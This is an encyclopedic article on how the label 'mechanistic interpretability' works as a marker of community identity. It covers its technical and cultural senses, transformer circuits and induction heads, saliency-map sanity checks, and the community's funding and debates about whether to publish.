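# "Mechanistic interpretability" as a marker of community identity

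## What interpretability research is, who does it, and four meanings of one label

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of neural networks to try to work out how they produce their outputs. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the phrase in 2020 to distinguish one way of studying image models from another. The phrase now also names a community. Many of its members took up the subject because they worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and when they turned to language models, academics had already been doing similar work for years under other names. So a paper can count as "mechanistic" because of its methods or because its authors belong to this community. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites a post by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, who still did not quite understand the difference between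 mechanistic and non-mechanistic work and thought it "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

### What there is to interpret

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training makes small changes to the weights, over and over, until the outputs are good, and after that they usually stay fixed. People choose the training procedure but not the individual weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that designers specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns.

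Activations are the intermediate results of the calculation for one input. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same. The calculation runs in stages, called layers, and each layer works on the activations that the previous one produced.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. A layer adds to the list and does not overwrite it, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory. If *h* stands for the list as it enters a layer, the layer does two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

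*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For a given token, each head scores every token it can look back to, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information already at each token separately; some studies have traced the recall of facts to it. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what one head contributed, remove it, and see how the output changes.

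Interpreting a network means saying something true about these numbers that a person can follow. One researcher may want to know whether the activations carry the information that a sentence is in the past tense. Another may want to know which heads the model needs to get a verb right, or what procedure those heads carry out together. Early studies often looked at single neurons, meaning single activations, and some were easy to understand. In the mid-2010s, for example, researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, so much work now studies directions, which are patterns across many activations, and circuits, which are small sets of connected components that together carry out a task.

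### Three groups of researchers

The NLP interpretability community grew up inside natural language processing, the academic study and building of software for human language. Older systems in that field relied on features that a linguist could read, such as parts of speech. Neural networks replaced them, which raised the question of whether the networks had learned the same categories on their own. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) organises much of the early literature around what linguistic information a network captures. The readers are mostly other NLP researchers, with some linguists and psychologists, and the papers are peer reviewed at the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The community's own workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in October 2018. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała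 and Linzen, 2019) reports 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups for that meeting. In 2020 the ACL's main conference opened a track for the subject. BlackboxNLP held its ninth edition in Budapest in October 2026, and the *Call for Papers* for that edition lists mechanistic interpretability as one of sixteen topics.

Explainable AI is an older field that aims to explain AI decisions to people outside it, such as the applicant, the loan officer and perhaps a judge who want to know why a bank's model turned down a loan. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and it caught on after DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up the subject. DARPA's programme began in 2016, and its aims included giving end users "an explanation of individual decisions", as quoted in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms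 and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019). *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists four audiences: the data scientists who build a system, the person who operates it, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges or auditors who examine it afterwards. Typical methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools of this kind, and for images the result is often a saliency map, which shows which pixels mattered most. The field has its own annual world conference. Ferreira's *CFP* (2025) for the 2026 meeting addresses philosophers, psychologists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and the proceedings appear in a Springer series, according to the French research network GDR IASIS.

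People in explainable AI tend to count mechanistic interpretability as part of their own field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) do so in *Unboxing the Black Box*, though they separate explainability (why a system gave a particular output) from interpretability (how it works inside). The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) are less satisfied with this grouping. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, they object that explainable AI takes a divide-and-conquer approach and so never shows how a trained system works as a whole. The outward-looking description also doesn't fit everyone in explainable AI. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) distinguishes a strand concerned with debugging models from one concerned with law, ethics and trust.

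The mechanistic community consists of researchers who entered interpretability through AI safety or through the circuits work at OpenAI and later Anthropic. They want to reverse-engineer networks, roughly as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program, and many of them hope to find dangerous behaviour before it does harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended readers as researchers and developers, with end users and the public at most an indirect concern. Until mid-2023 most of the work appeared on company research pages, blogs and forums such as LessWrong. Since then more of it has gone to general machine learning conferences and to workshops the community set up. Academic databases miss much of this literature. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, "interpretable machine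 learning" returned 960 publications for 2024, while "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned 23. They attribute the low count partly to the blogs and forums, which such databases do not index, and partly to authors who do this kind of research without using the name.

### The four senses

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four things that people mean by the label:

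1. In the narrow technical sense, it covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
2. In the broad technical sense, it covers any research that describes a network's internals, whether weights or activations.
3. In the narrow cultural sense, it covers any research that comes from the mechanistic community.
4. In the broad cultural sense, it covers any interpretability research at all, above all on language models.

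The first of these needs the most explanation. A causal model describes a system as a set of variables that affect one another, and a causal mechanism is a function that takes some variables (the causes) to others (the effects) in a regular way. In an electric kettle, one function leads from the switch to the current, and another from the current to the temperature of the water. Calling these functions causal means that they describe how the kettle would respond to interference. For example, if someone cut the current while the switch was on, the water would stay cold.

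A neural network suits this treatment unusually well because a researcher can read and overwrite every intermediate value, which nobody can do with a brain. The network's own arithmetic is already a complete causal model of the network, but it has billions of variables and doesn't help anyone understand it. Researchers therefore look for a much smaller model that stays faithful to the large one. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability requires the smaller model to describe a mechanism at the level of the network's intermediate activations that explains at least part of how the input leads to the output.

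Input-output tests don't reveal the steps between input and output. An experimenter can change one word in a prompt, see the answer change, and correctly conclude that the word caused the difference. But as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can produce identical answers through quite different internal processes, and comparing only those answers can't distinguish the models.

Correlational studies examine a model's internals but don't establish causation, because a network may carry information that it does not use. Belinkov and Glass cite a 2017 machine translation study by Vanmassenhove and colleagues. A simple classifier could read the correct tense from the translation model's internal encoding of a sentence about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some of the information was lost before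 the output. That may well be right, but the classifier's accuracy alone could not have shown it. Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out whether the model relies on something in them.

Induction heads are the standard example of a finding that passes. Given the text "ABABA", a language model tends to continue with "B". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic explained this by two kinds of attention head working together. A head in an early layer records, at each token, which token came just before it. At the final "A", a head in a later layer attends to a token recorded as following an "A". That token is a "B", so the head raises the score of "B" as the next token.

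Atticus Geiger, Aaron Mueller and others who work on causal methods have argued for a stricter definition, under which a mechanistic explanation must trace a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Induction heads would not qualify, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern and how attention to an earlier "B" turns into a prediction of "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the stricter definition has not caught on. That is unsurprising, since it would exclude most of the early work that made the term famous. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* noted that the community still had no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

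The broad technical sense arose because reverse engineering starts with inspection, and people began to call the inspection mechanistic too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, for example, divide mechanistic methods into those that intervene on a network and those that only observe it. Barez and colleagues use both technical senses in one survey. Their statement of scope requires work on a model's internals and causal claims backed by interventions, but their formal definition requires only that researchers examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Even this looser sense excludes LIME and SHAP, which can treat the model as a black box. According to the machine learning newsletter mindfulmodeler, an older term, "model-specific interpretability", would already cover many of the methods.

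Neither cultural sense is defined by method. The narrow one refers to a group of people. The broad one came into use as NLP researchers adopted the label, partly because students and funders were looking for it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the narrow usage in a footnote but extend the term to earlier and parallel work on language and vision.

### One study, two authors

A 2016 study shows how research can fit some meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" but not others. Xing Shi and colleagues asked whether translation software learns grammar. They trained two neural networks, one to translate English into French and the other English into German. They then ran the trained networks on sentences that already had grammatical labels and recorded the activations. Next, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the labels from the activations. The probes did well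 enough for them to conclude that the networks had learned a good deal of syntax, with local details better preserved in the lower layer and more global information higher up.

Suppose two people carry out this study today on the same language model. One is a doctoral student in computational linguistics who goes to ACL conferences every year. The other has a physics degree and came to interpretability last summer through an AI safety fellowship. They use the same sentences and code and produce the same graphs.

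In the narrow technical sense, neither paper is mechanistic. Neither author changed an activation, so neither can say whether the model uses the grammar that the probe found. The probe may even have learned some of that grammar itself, since Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported at the first BlackboxNLP workshop that probes also scored quite well on networks with random, untrained weights. Both papers are mechanistic in the broad technical sense, because they describe activations, and in the broad cultural sense, because they are interpretability research. Only the narrow cultural sense separates them, since it includes just the physicist's paper.

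Better methods would not close that gap. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues took the further step in 2018: they trained probes to detect whether a language model was keeping track of a singular or a plural subject, then used the probes' errors to push the model's activations towards the right answer, and found that the model got more of its verbs right. If our two authors added the same experiment, both papers would move towards the narrow technical sense together. The linguist's would still be outside the narrow cultural one. (Giulianelli's paper, as it happens, won the best paper award at that first BlackboxNLP workshop, well over a year before the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in public.)

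### Who counts as a member

Using the narrow cultural sense requires a rule for deciding which community a paper comes from. Saphra and Wiegreffe give one in a footnote, based on a paper's lead authors. A paper is mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic community or the wider alignment community, which works on making AI systems behave as people intend. It belongs to NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers around the ACL. Most of the papers they class as mechanistic also carry the label or appeared at a mechanistic venue, so the rule is less arbitrary in practice than it sounds.

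Still, the rule classifies people, and a reader cannot apply it without knowing something about their careers. It defines mechanistic researchers by where they came from, but NLP researchers by whom they are close to now. Someone who arrived through a safety fellowship in 2022 and has published at ACL conferences ever since fits both definitions, while someone trained in explainable AI may fit neither. The rule also comes from the NLP side, since Saphra presented work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop and *Mechanistic?* appeared at the seventh. Wiegreffe's slides for the talk there called for a show of hands, first from people who identified with the NLP interpretability community and then from those who identified with the mechanistic one, and people could raise a hand for both.

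This matters little for work from before 2023, because few people were active in both communities then, but it matters a good deal for papers like the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues. Fazl Barez helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2024. His co-authors include Saphra and Hassan Sajjad, who was already probing translation models in 2017. The rule would classify the whole survey by how its first two authors entered the field.

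## 2020: A term coined to set circuits apart from saliency maps

Chris Olah says he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, machine learning in 2020 mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency.

### How to compute a saliency map

Suppose an image classifier has labelled a photograph "dog". A researcher who wants to know which pixels mattered can take the score *S* that the network computed for "dog" and work backwards through the layers with the chain rule from calculus. This gives one number for every pixel value: the rate at which *S* would rise or fall if that value changed very slightly. (Training uses the same backward calculation to find the effect of each weight on the error.) With *x* for the pixel values, the map is

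*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*

*E* has the same shape as the photograph, so the researcher can display it as a picture, usually with the largest values brightest.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-input model, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, whose gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂). If the weights are 5 and 0.1, a small change to the first input moves the output fifty times as far as the same change to the second, so the map is bright at the first input and nearly dark at the second. Different weights would give a different map. In a real network, the gradient also depends on the photograph and describes only the effect of tiny changes to it.

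Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy, so researchers proposed many refinements. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero during the backward pass. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the image. GradCAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, so its map is coarse. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by Guided Backpropagation's to recover fine detail.

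### The sanity checks

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph is, so researchers often chose a method by how appealing its maps looked. Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, proposed two tests that don't require a correct map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested the maps on Inception v3, a trained image classifier, by replacing its weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and continuing until no trained weights remained. At each stage, the maps were recomputed for the same images. A map that explains the trained network should degrade as the trained weights are replaced. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps barely did, even when every weight was random.

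Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with plus and minus signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Anyone who only looked at the picture would have missed this. The outline remained because the method multiplies by the image, and a photograph of a bird multiplied by random numbers still looks a good deal like a bird.

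In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to fit more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than guessing on new ones. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers compare this to CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned at random never explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

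They also found that the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions in an image and uses no trained network. A dog's edges are in the same place as the dog, so a map of them looks like a good explanation of the label "dog".

These results counted against some methods and against judging any method by eye, but not against saliency maps in general. Adebayo and colleagues said they were not offering "a verdict on existing methods". Follow-up results are mixed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights, which fits the 2018 results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. When images contained two objects and networks were trained to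 classify one or the other, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified test.

Scepticism had spread well before these replies. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven critical papers from 2016 to 2020, including the one by Adebayo and colleagues.

### Why Olah wanted another word

In 2024 posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah recalls that many of his colleagues at Google Brain, where he worked before OpenAI, deeply distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a term that would show such people he was doing something else, so that they might "give it a second look". He had already described a similar remark by a colleague in a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, where he invited sceptics in the audience to argue with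 him afterwards.

His objection to saliency maps would apply even to a method that passed every sanity check. In a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he granted that a principled saliency map might show which part of an image led a model to answer "dog", but said it still wouldn't show what algorithm the model ran to get there. In his version of the compiled-program analogy, the activations are the computer's memory while the program runs, and reverse engineering the weights requires understanding the activations too.

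These explanations all date from 2023 or later, when the term was already well known, and there is less evidence from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. They quote its opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), on understanding "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". Those words come from a note on author contributions at the end, which describes work that Olah began in 2018. The essay describes the method but never uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and its main text never mentions saliency maps. There, Olah and colleagues contrast their approach with attempts to give "simple explanations of an entire neural network's behavior".

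Olah's later account is still believable, because the group was making roughly the same distinction at the time. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss and colleagues, 2021), another article in the thread, notes that people often visualise activations, gradients and attributions (the family that includes saliency maps) but rarely look at weights beyond the first layer.

### Features, circuits and universality

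The network in *Zoom In* is InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often just one neuron, and it typically responds to something a person can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study and understand these too.
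3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their last claim, universality, was also their weakest. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks, but they called the evidence anecdotal. If universality proved false, they wrote, researchers might have to focus on a handful of socially important models.

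The curve detectors also provide the clearest example of a circuit. Each of these neurons responds to curves with one orientation and a radius of around 60 pixels, and takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection between an early detector and a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. The network multiplies the early detector's activations in a five-by-five patch by these weights, adds the products to those from the later neuron's other inputs, and sets the total to zero if it is negative.

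When Olah and colleagues displayed the grid for two detectors with the same orientation, the large positive weights formed a curve. The later neuron therefore activates when the early detectors detect short pieces of curve all along an arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights, so a curve that bends the other way suppresses it. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve detector.

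Since this is a procedure, someone can try to rebuild it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of an artificial version by hand and tested it on synthetic curves. Its neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues also pointed out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, but they admitted that the real curve detectors had many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

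Other parts of the network were messier. One neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere, a neuron detected cars by combining windows above with wheels below, but in the next layer the network spread its representation of cars over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition. (Critics later complained that they had neglected earlier work on entanglement.)

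The thread appeared in Distill, an online machine learning journal, which invited short articles on single circuits and comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Distill described the contents as "early stage exploratory research". Anyone could join the Slack channel where the work was organised, and by the end of January 2021 it had more than 600 members. Existing contributors decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor would settle any disagreements. The mechanistic community later came to favour quick, informal publication in its own venues, and the thread was an early example. There was a good reason for it at this point, because a paper about one small family of neurons was an odd submission for a machine learning conference.

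### What NLP researchers had by then

The ACL's first interpretability track opened four months after *Zoom In* appeared, and BlackboxNLP had been meeting since 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP interpretability researchers occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision but worked mainly on probes, attention, neurons and the geometry of representations.

Many probing studies had found the same pattern across layers as Shi and colleagues, and by 2019 researchers were demanding proper baselines for probes. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that attention patterns in the language model BERT correlated with syntax, and Elena Voita and colleagues found causal evidence of a connection. A dispute followed over whether attention explains a model's outputs at all, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the papers. Other researchers studied single neurons. Anthony Bau and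 colleagues, for instance, identified important neurons in translation models and used them to control the translations. Many neuron studies checked their findings by intervening on the network, though few relied on interventions from the start.

In 2018, the NLP researchers Zhang and Bowman ran probes on networks with random weights. This was nearly the same sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues used that year, and it also raised doubts about a popular method.

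Earlier researchers had mostly not tried to read algorithms off a network's weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the circuits project was the first to map the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. The pre-2020 NLP work that Saphra and Wiegreffe list is mainly about activations and attention patterns, so it does not obviously contradict this claim.

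### Who read whom

*Zoom In* has 44 references. Six are to neuroscience papers and five are to papers on networks trained on text, but none are to papers from ACL venues. This is unsurprising for an essay about an image model, but it matches a broader pattern that Saphra (2021), in *Against Monodomainism*, measured with Google Scholar searches of papers from ICML 2020, one of the main general machine learning conferences. A search for citations to CVPR, a single computer vision conference, returned 541 papers, while a search for citations to the ACL and its sister conferences returned 169. The gap was wider for datasets, with 264 papers mentioning MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, and 16 mentioning either of two standard text collections.

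Saphra explained this by calling vision the "unmarked" domain, a term from linguistics for the default that needs no label. People who worked on image classifiers said they worked in machine learning, while Saphra, who studied how language models learn, said "machine learning and natural language processing".

The count is a rough measure of reading habits. It covers all of machine learning, not just interpretability, and a paper could cite CVPR only because it used ResNet, a standard image network published there. The transformer, by contrast, first appeared at a general machine learning conference, so citing it would not count as citing the ACL. Saphra also did not count how often ACL papers cited ICML or CVPR. Still, the numbers make it plausible that someone could be well read in mainstream machine learning in 2020 and know little of what BlackboxNLP had published. NLP researchers borrowed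 saliency methods, which suggests that ideas spread more easily from mainstream machine learning to NLP than in the other direction.

### What the contrast meant for NLP

Olah was contrasting circuits with saliency maps, not judging probing, attention analysis or the study of neurons in language models. In the 2024 interview, he said one might see probing as part of mechanistic interpretability, though not everyone who does it would identify with the term. He did describe a difference in attitude, saying that people in his field try to work from the bottom up, without assuming in advance what a network contains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) likewise treats a causal, bottom-up perspective as the distinguishing feature. The difference is real, since a probe needs a target chosen beforehand, such as the tense of a verb, but Olah doesn't give it as his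 reason for coining the term.

Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the distinction between circuits and saliency maps identified something new in computer vision. In NLP, the same distinction would have excluded very little, because most interpretability researchers there were already studying the inside of the network. It therefore gave newcomers to language models no reason to think the existing literature was about something else. It also stopped being a good description of the mechanistic community, whose members later took up gradient methods themselves.

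## 2021 to early 2023: A separate community forms around language models

By late 2021, several researchers from the Circuits thread had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, a new AI company. There they started a successor, the Transformer Circuits thread, which studied language models instead of image models. Its first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), came out that December. The paper compares mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code and defines it as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers". Saphra and Wiegreffe call this the first explicit definition of the term.

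The new team did the work for safety reasons. Developers and users kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in large models years after training. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering could help researchers explain such problems, and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built.

### Very small models

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. By comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's large commercial language model of the time, has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. The researchers called leaving out MLPs a major weakness, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, but they had made much less progress on understanding them. Without MLPs, most of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition, which a person can work through.

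If *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers for token *i*, an attention head at that token scores an earlier token *j* like this:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*Q* *h*ᵢ) · (*K* *h*ⱼ)

*Q* and *K* are grids of weights. Researchers call the first bracket the query and the second the key. The dot means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products, so a query and a key that match give a high score. The head converts the scores into proportions *A*ᵢⱼ and then adds this to the list for token *i*:

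Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *V* *h*ⱼ

*V* is another grid (strictly, the product of two grids). *Q* and *K* determine where the head takes information from, and *V* determines what effect the information has.

This separation explains some odd mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head might attend to "keep" when the current word is "in" or "at", and raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". That helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the head cannot link "in" to "mind" in particular, so it also raises the scores for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors by reading the weights.

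### How two heads continue "ABABA"

Most attention heads in the one-layer models copied earlier tokens. They attended to a token that could plausibly come next, based on training data statistics, and raised its score. Two-layer models had a better way to copy, which worked even for tokens that never occurred together in training.

Take "ABABA" again, with one token per letter. At the final "A", a one-layer head can look back at both "B"s, but nothing in the list for a "B" records which token came before it. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head in the first layer adds that record:

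| Position | Token | What the first head records | Does the record match the final "A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no earlier letter | no |
| 2 | B | the previous token was A | yes |
| 3 | A | the previous token was B | no |
| 4 | B | the previous token was A | yes |
| 5 | A | the previous token was B | no |

The induction head, in the second layer, computes its query from the current "A" and its keys from the first head's records. The query therefore matches the keys at positions 2 and 4, and *V* copies the "B"s there.

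Let *t*ⱼ be the token at position *j*. In general, the second head attends from position *i* to every *j* where *t*ⱼ₋₁ = *t*ᵢ, and raises the score of *t*ⱼ. Elhage and colleagues call the connection between the two heads K-composition, because the first head affects the second through the second head's keys.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary language statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the combined grids should match each token with itself and raise the score of whatever token the head attends to. All the induction heads scored near the extreme on a summary measure of both properties, though the researchers weren't sure it was the best measure.

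NLP researchers had been describing individual attention heads for years. Such a description of an induction head would show that it often attends to an earlier copy of the token that comes next, but not how it finds the right token before the model has predicted it. That depends on another head, one layer down. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with moving from single predictable heads, such as those Olga Kovaleva and colleagues characterised in 2019, to the interaction between pairs. They add that it also excited NLP interpretability researchers.

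In the founding paper on language models, Elhage and colleagues pointed readers to the academic literature. They wrote that they were following the lead of earlier papers on attention heads, discussed the academic dispute over whether attention explains a model's outputs, and said they were not claiming that their conceptual points were necessarily novel. They thought their work differed most in its goal, which was to explain the mechanism end to end, whereas earlier papers had described attention patterns.

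In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published the follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They looked for the same heads in larger models and linked them to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. Neel Nanda, who worked on both papers, told the podcast AXRP in early 2023 that the team had found induction heads in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion weights (GPT-3 has 175 billion).

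### Forums, training and money

Anthropic published the first paper on its own website, along with a set of YouTube videos. A post called *Transformer Circuits* announced it on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment. One of the paper's authors replied to the post with news of the second paper. A software bug had distorted one of the diagrams, and the team later added a correction to the web page.

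Besides the forums, members met in a reading group on Discord, in a Slack workspace for open-source work and, in 2023, at an invitation-only workshop at MIT. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that this led the two communities to misread each other. Mechanistic researchers may have thought that NLP researchers stayed away from the forums because they weren't interested, but many NLP researchers did not know the discussion existed.

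*Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, published in November 2022 by the London AI safety company Conjecture, describes the field from the inside. Conjecture counted five organisations in it: itself, Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Academics and independent researchers also took part, but most of the work happened outside universities. According to Conjecture, most researchers had taken up the subject because they thought it would help make AI safe. If powerful AI was only a few years away, waiting for people to advance through academic careers seemed too slow. Conjecture suggested recruiting computational neuroscientists, physicists, computer scientists and engineers. Computer scientists include NLP researchers, but Conjecture did not single out those who had already spent years interpreting language models.

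Newcomers could get training elsewhere. Redwood ran a course called MLAB, and from 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) became a main route into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. By summer 2023, a fifth of MATS projects were on mechanistic interpretability, according to the Wikipedia article *Mechanistic interpretability*. Between 18 October and 21 December 2022, Nanda published teaching material that included a reading list, a guide to prerequisites, several recorded walkthroughs and a long glossary, according to the archive on his *Mechanistic interpretability* page. He was also writing a software library that made it easier to read and change a transformer's activations.

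The money came largely from people with the same concerns. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, asked for proposals that would advance "mechanistic understanding of neural networks". Olah, who had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", wrote that part of the call. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability.

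### Whether to publish

Some members worried that publishing research on how models work would do harm by helping people build more powerful ones, which many in the community feared. An example soon appeared in H3, a language model design that replaces most attention with a component that needs less computation on long texts. Its designers included a sketch of a two-layer attention model and credited the idea to Anthropic's induction heads paper. The designers of Hyena, which builds on H3, also thanked researchers who had studied the mechanisms of transformers. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about both designs, concluded that the designs probably wouldn't bring advanced AI much closer.

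The worry about H3 helped prompt *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan. They argued that publishing lets other people build on the work and find its mistakes, and that researchers need publications for their careers. They also thought the subject especially suitable for academic venues, since it was less speculative than other safety work and overlapped with established fields. They weighed these benefits against the risk that publishing would help make models more powerful. They recommended showing high-risk findings to a few trusted people first and widely publishing those with very little risk, such as another example of a circuit.

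Hobbhahn and Chan also ranked the options by audience, from a private document to a forum post, a preprint and finally a conference paper. They guessed that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had the highest proportion of alignment-minded readers of any public venue. A researcher who worried about capabilities could therefore post only on the forums as a precaution.

Contributors to the post disagreed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results freely among members but not with the wider world. Nanda opposed secrecy and wanted academics in the field, including some who were excited about capabilities. He thought beginners worried far too much. Even so, he told AXRP that helping capabilities was "by far my strongest guess" for how his own work might harm the world. In the comments, one reader praised the Transformer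 Circuits work but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful". Another doubted that interpretability was more likely than other research to improve capabilities.

Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post for the claim that some members of the alignment community advocated against publication. Soares and some of the commenters did, but Hobbhahn and Chan themselves favoured publishing most low-risk work. The debate also does not explain much of the community's absence from conferences, since people who had never planned an academic career had little reason to submit papers anyway.

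### How Nanda drew the line

Nanda's guides are the best record of how a member of the community described its boundaries. His *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) defines the field as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". Interpretability in general is the wider study of why AI systems do what they do. The glossary therefore defines mechanistic interpretability by its method. Its standard is demanding, but looser than Geiger and Mueller's, and it counts induction heads as an end-to-end circuit.

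In another part of the guide, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability. He attributed this to its "culture", its "research taste" and its approach to evidence, and did not use a strict technical test. A couple of months later, when AXRP's host asked what mechanistic interpretability was, Nanda called it "an annoyingly fuzzy question".

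Nanda's classification of ROME shows the difficulty. Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME in 2022 as a method for finding where a language model stores a fact and editing the weights to change it. They located the fact with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, even though he credited the technique to the ROME paper (others had used it earlier).

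Saphra and Wiegreffe take this as a sign that the distinction had become untenable. A more charitable reading is that Nanda was classifying work by its purpose. In his October reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, he told readers to study ROME's patching closely and to skim or skip the editing, which he found much less interesting for interpretability. Patching helps a researcher find out where a computation happens, while editing changes what the model does and does not require much understanding of it. This reading makes the classification coherent even though the technique is the same in both cases, but the classification fits poorly with ROME's place on a list of his favourite mechanistic papers. Conjecture mentioned Meng's work alongside Redwood's when it discussed causal methods.

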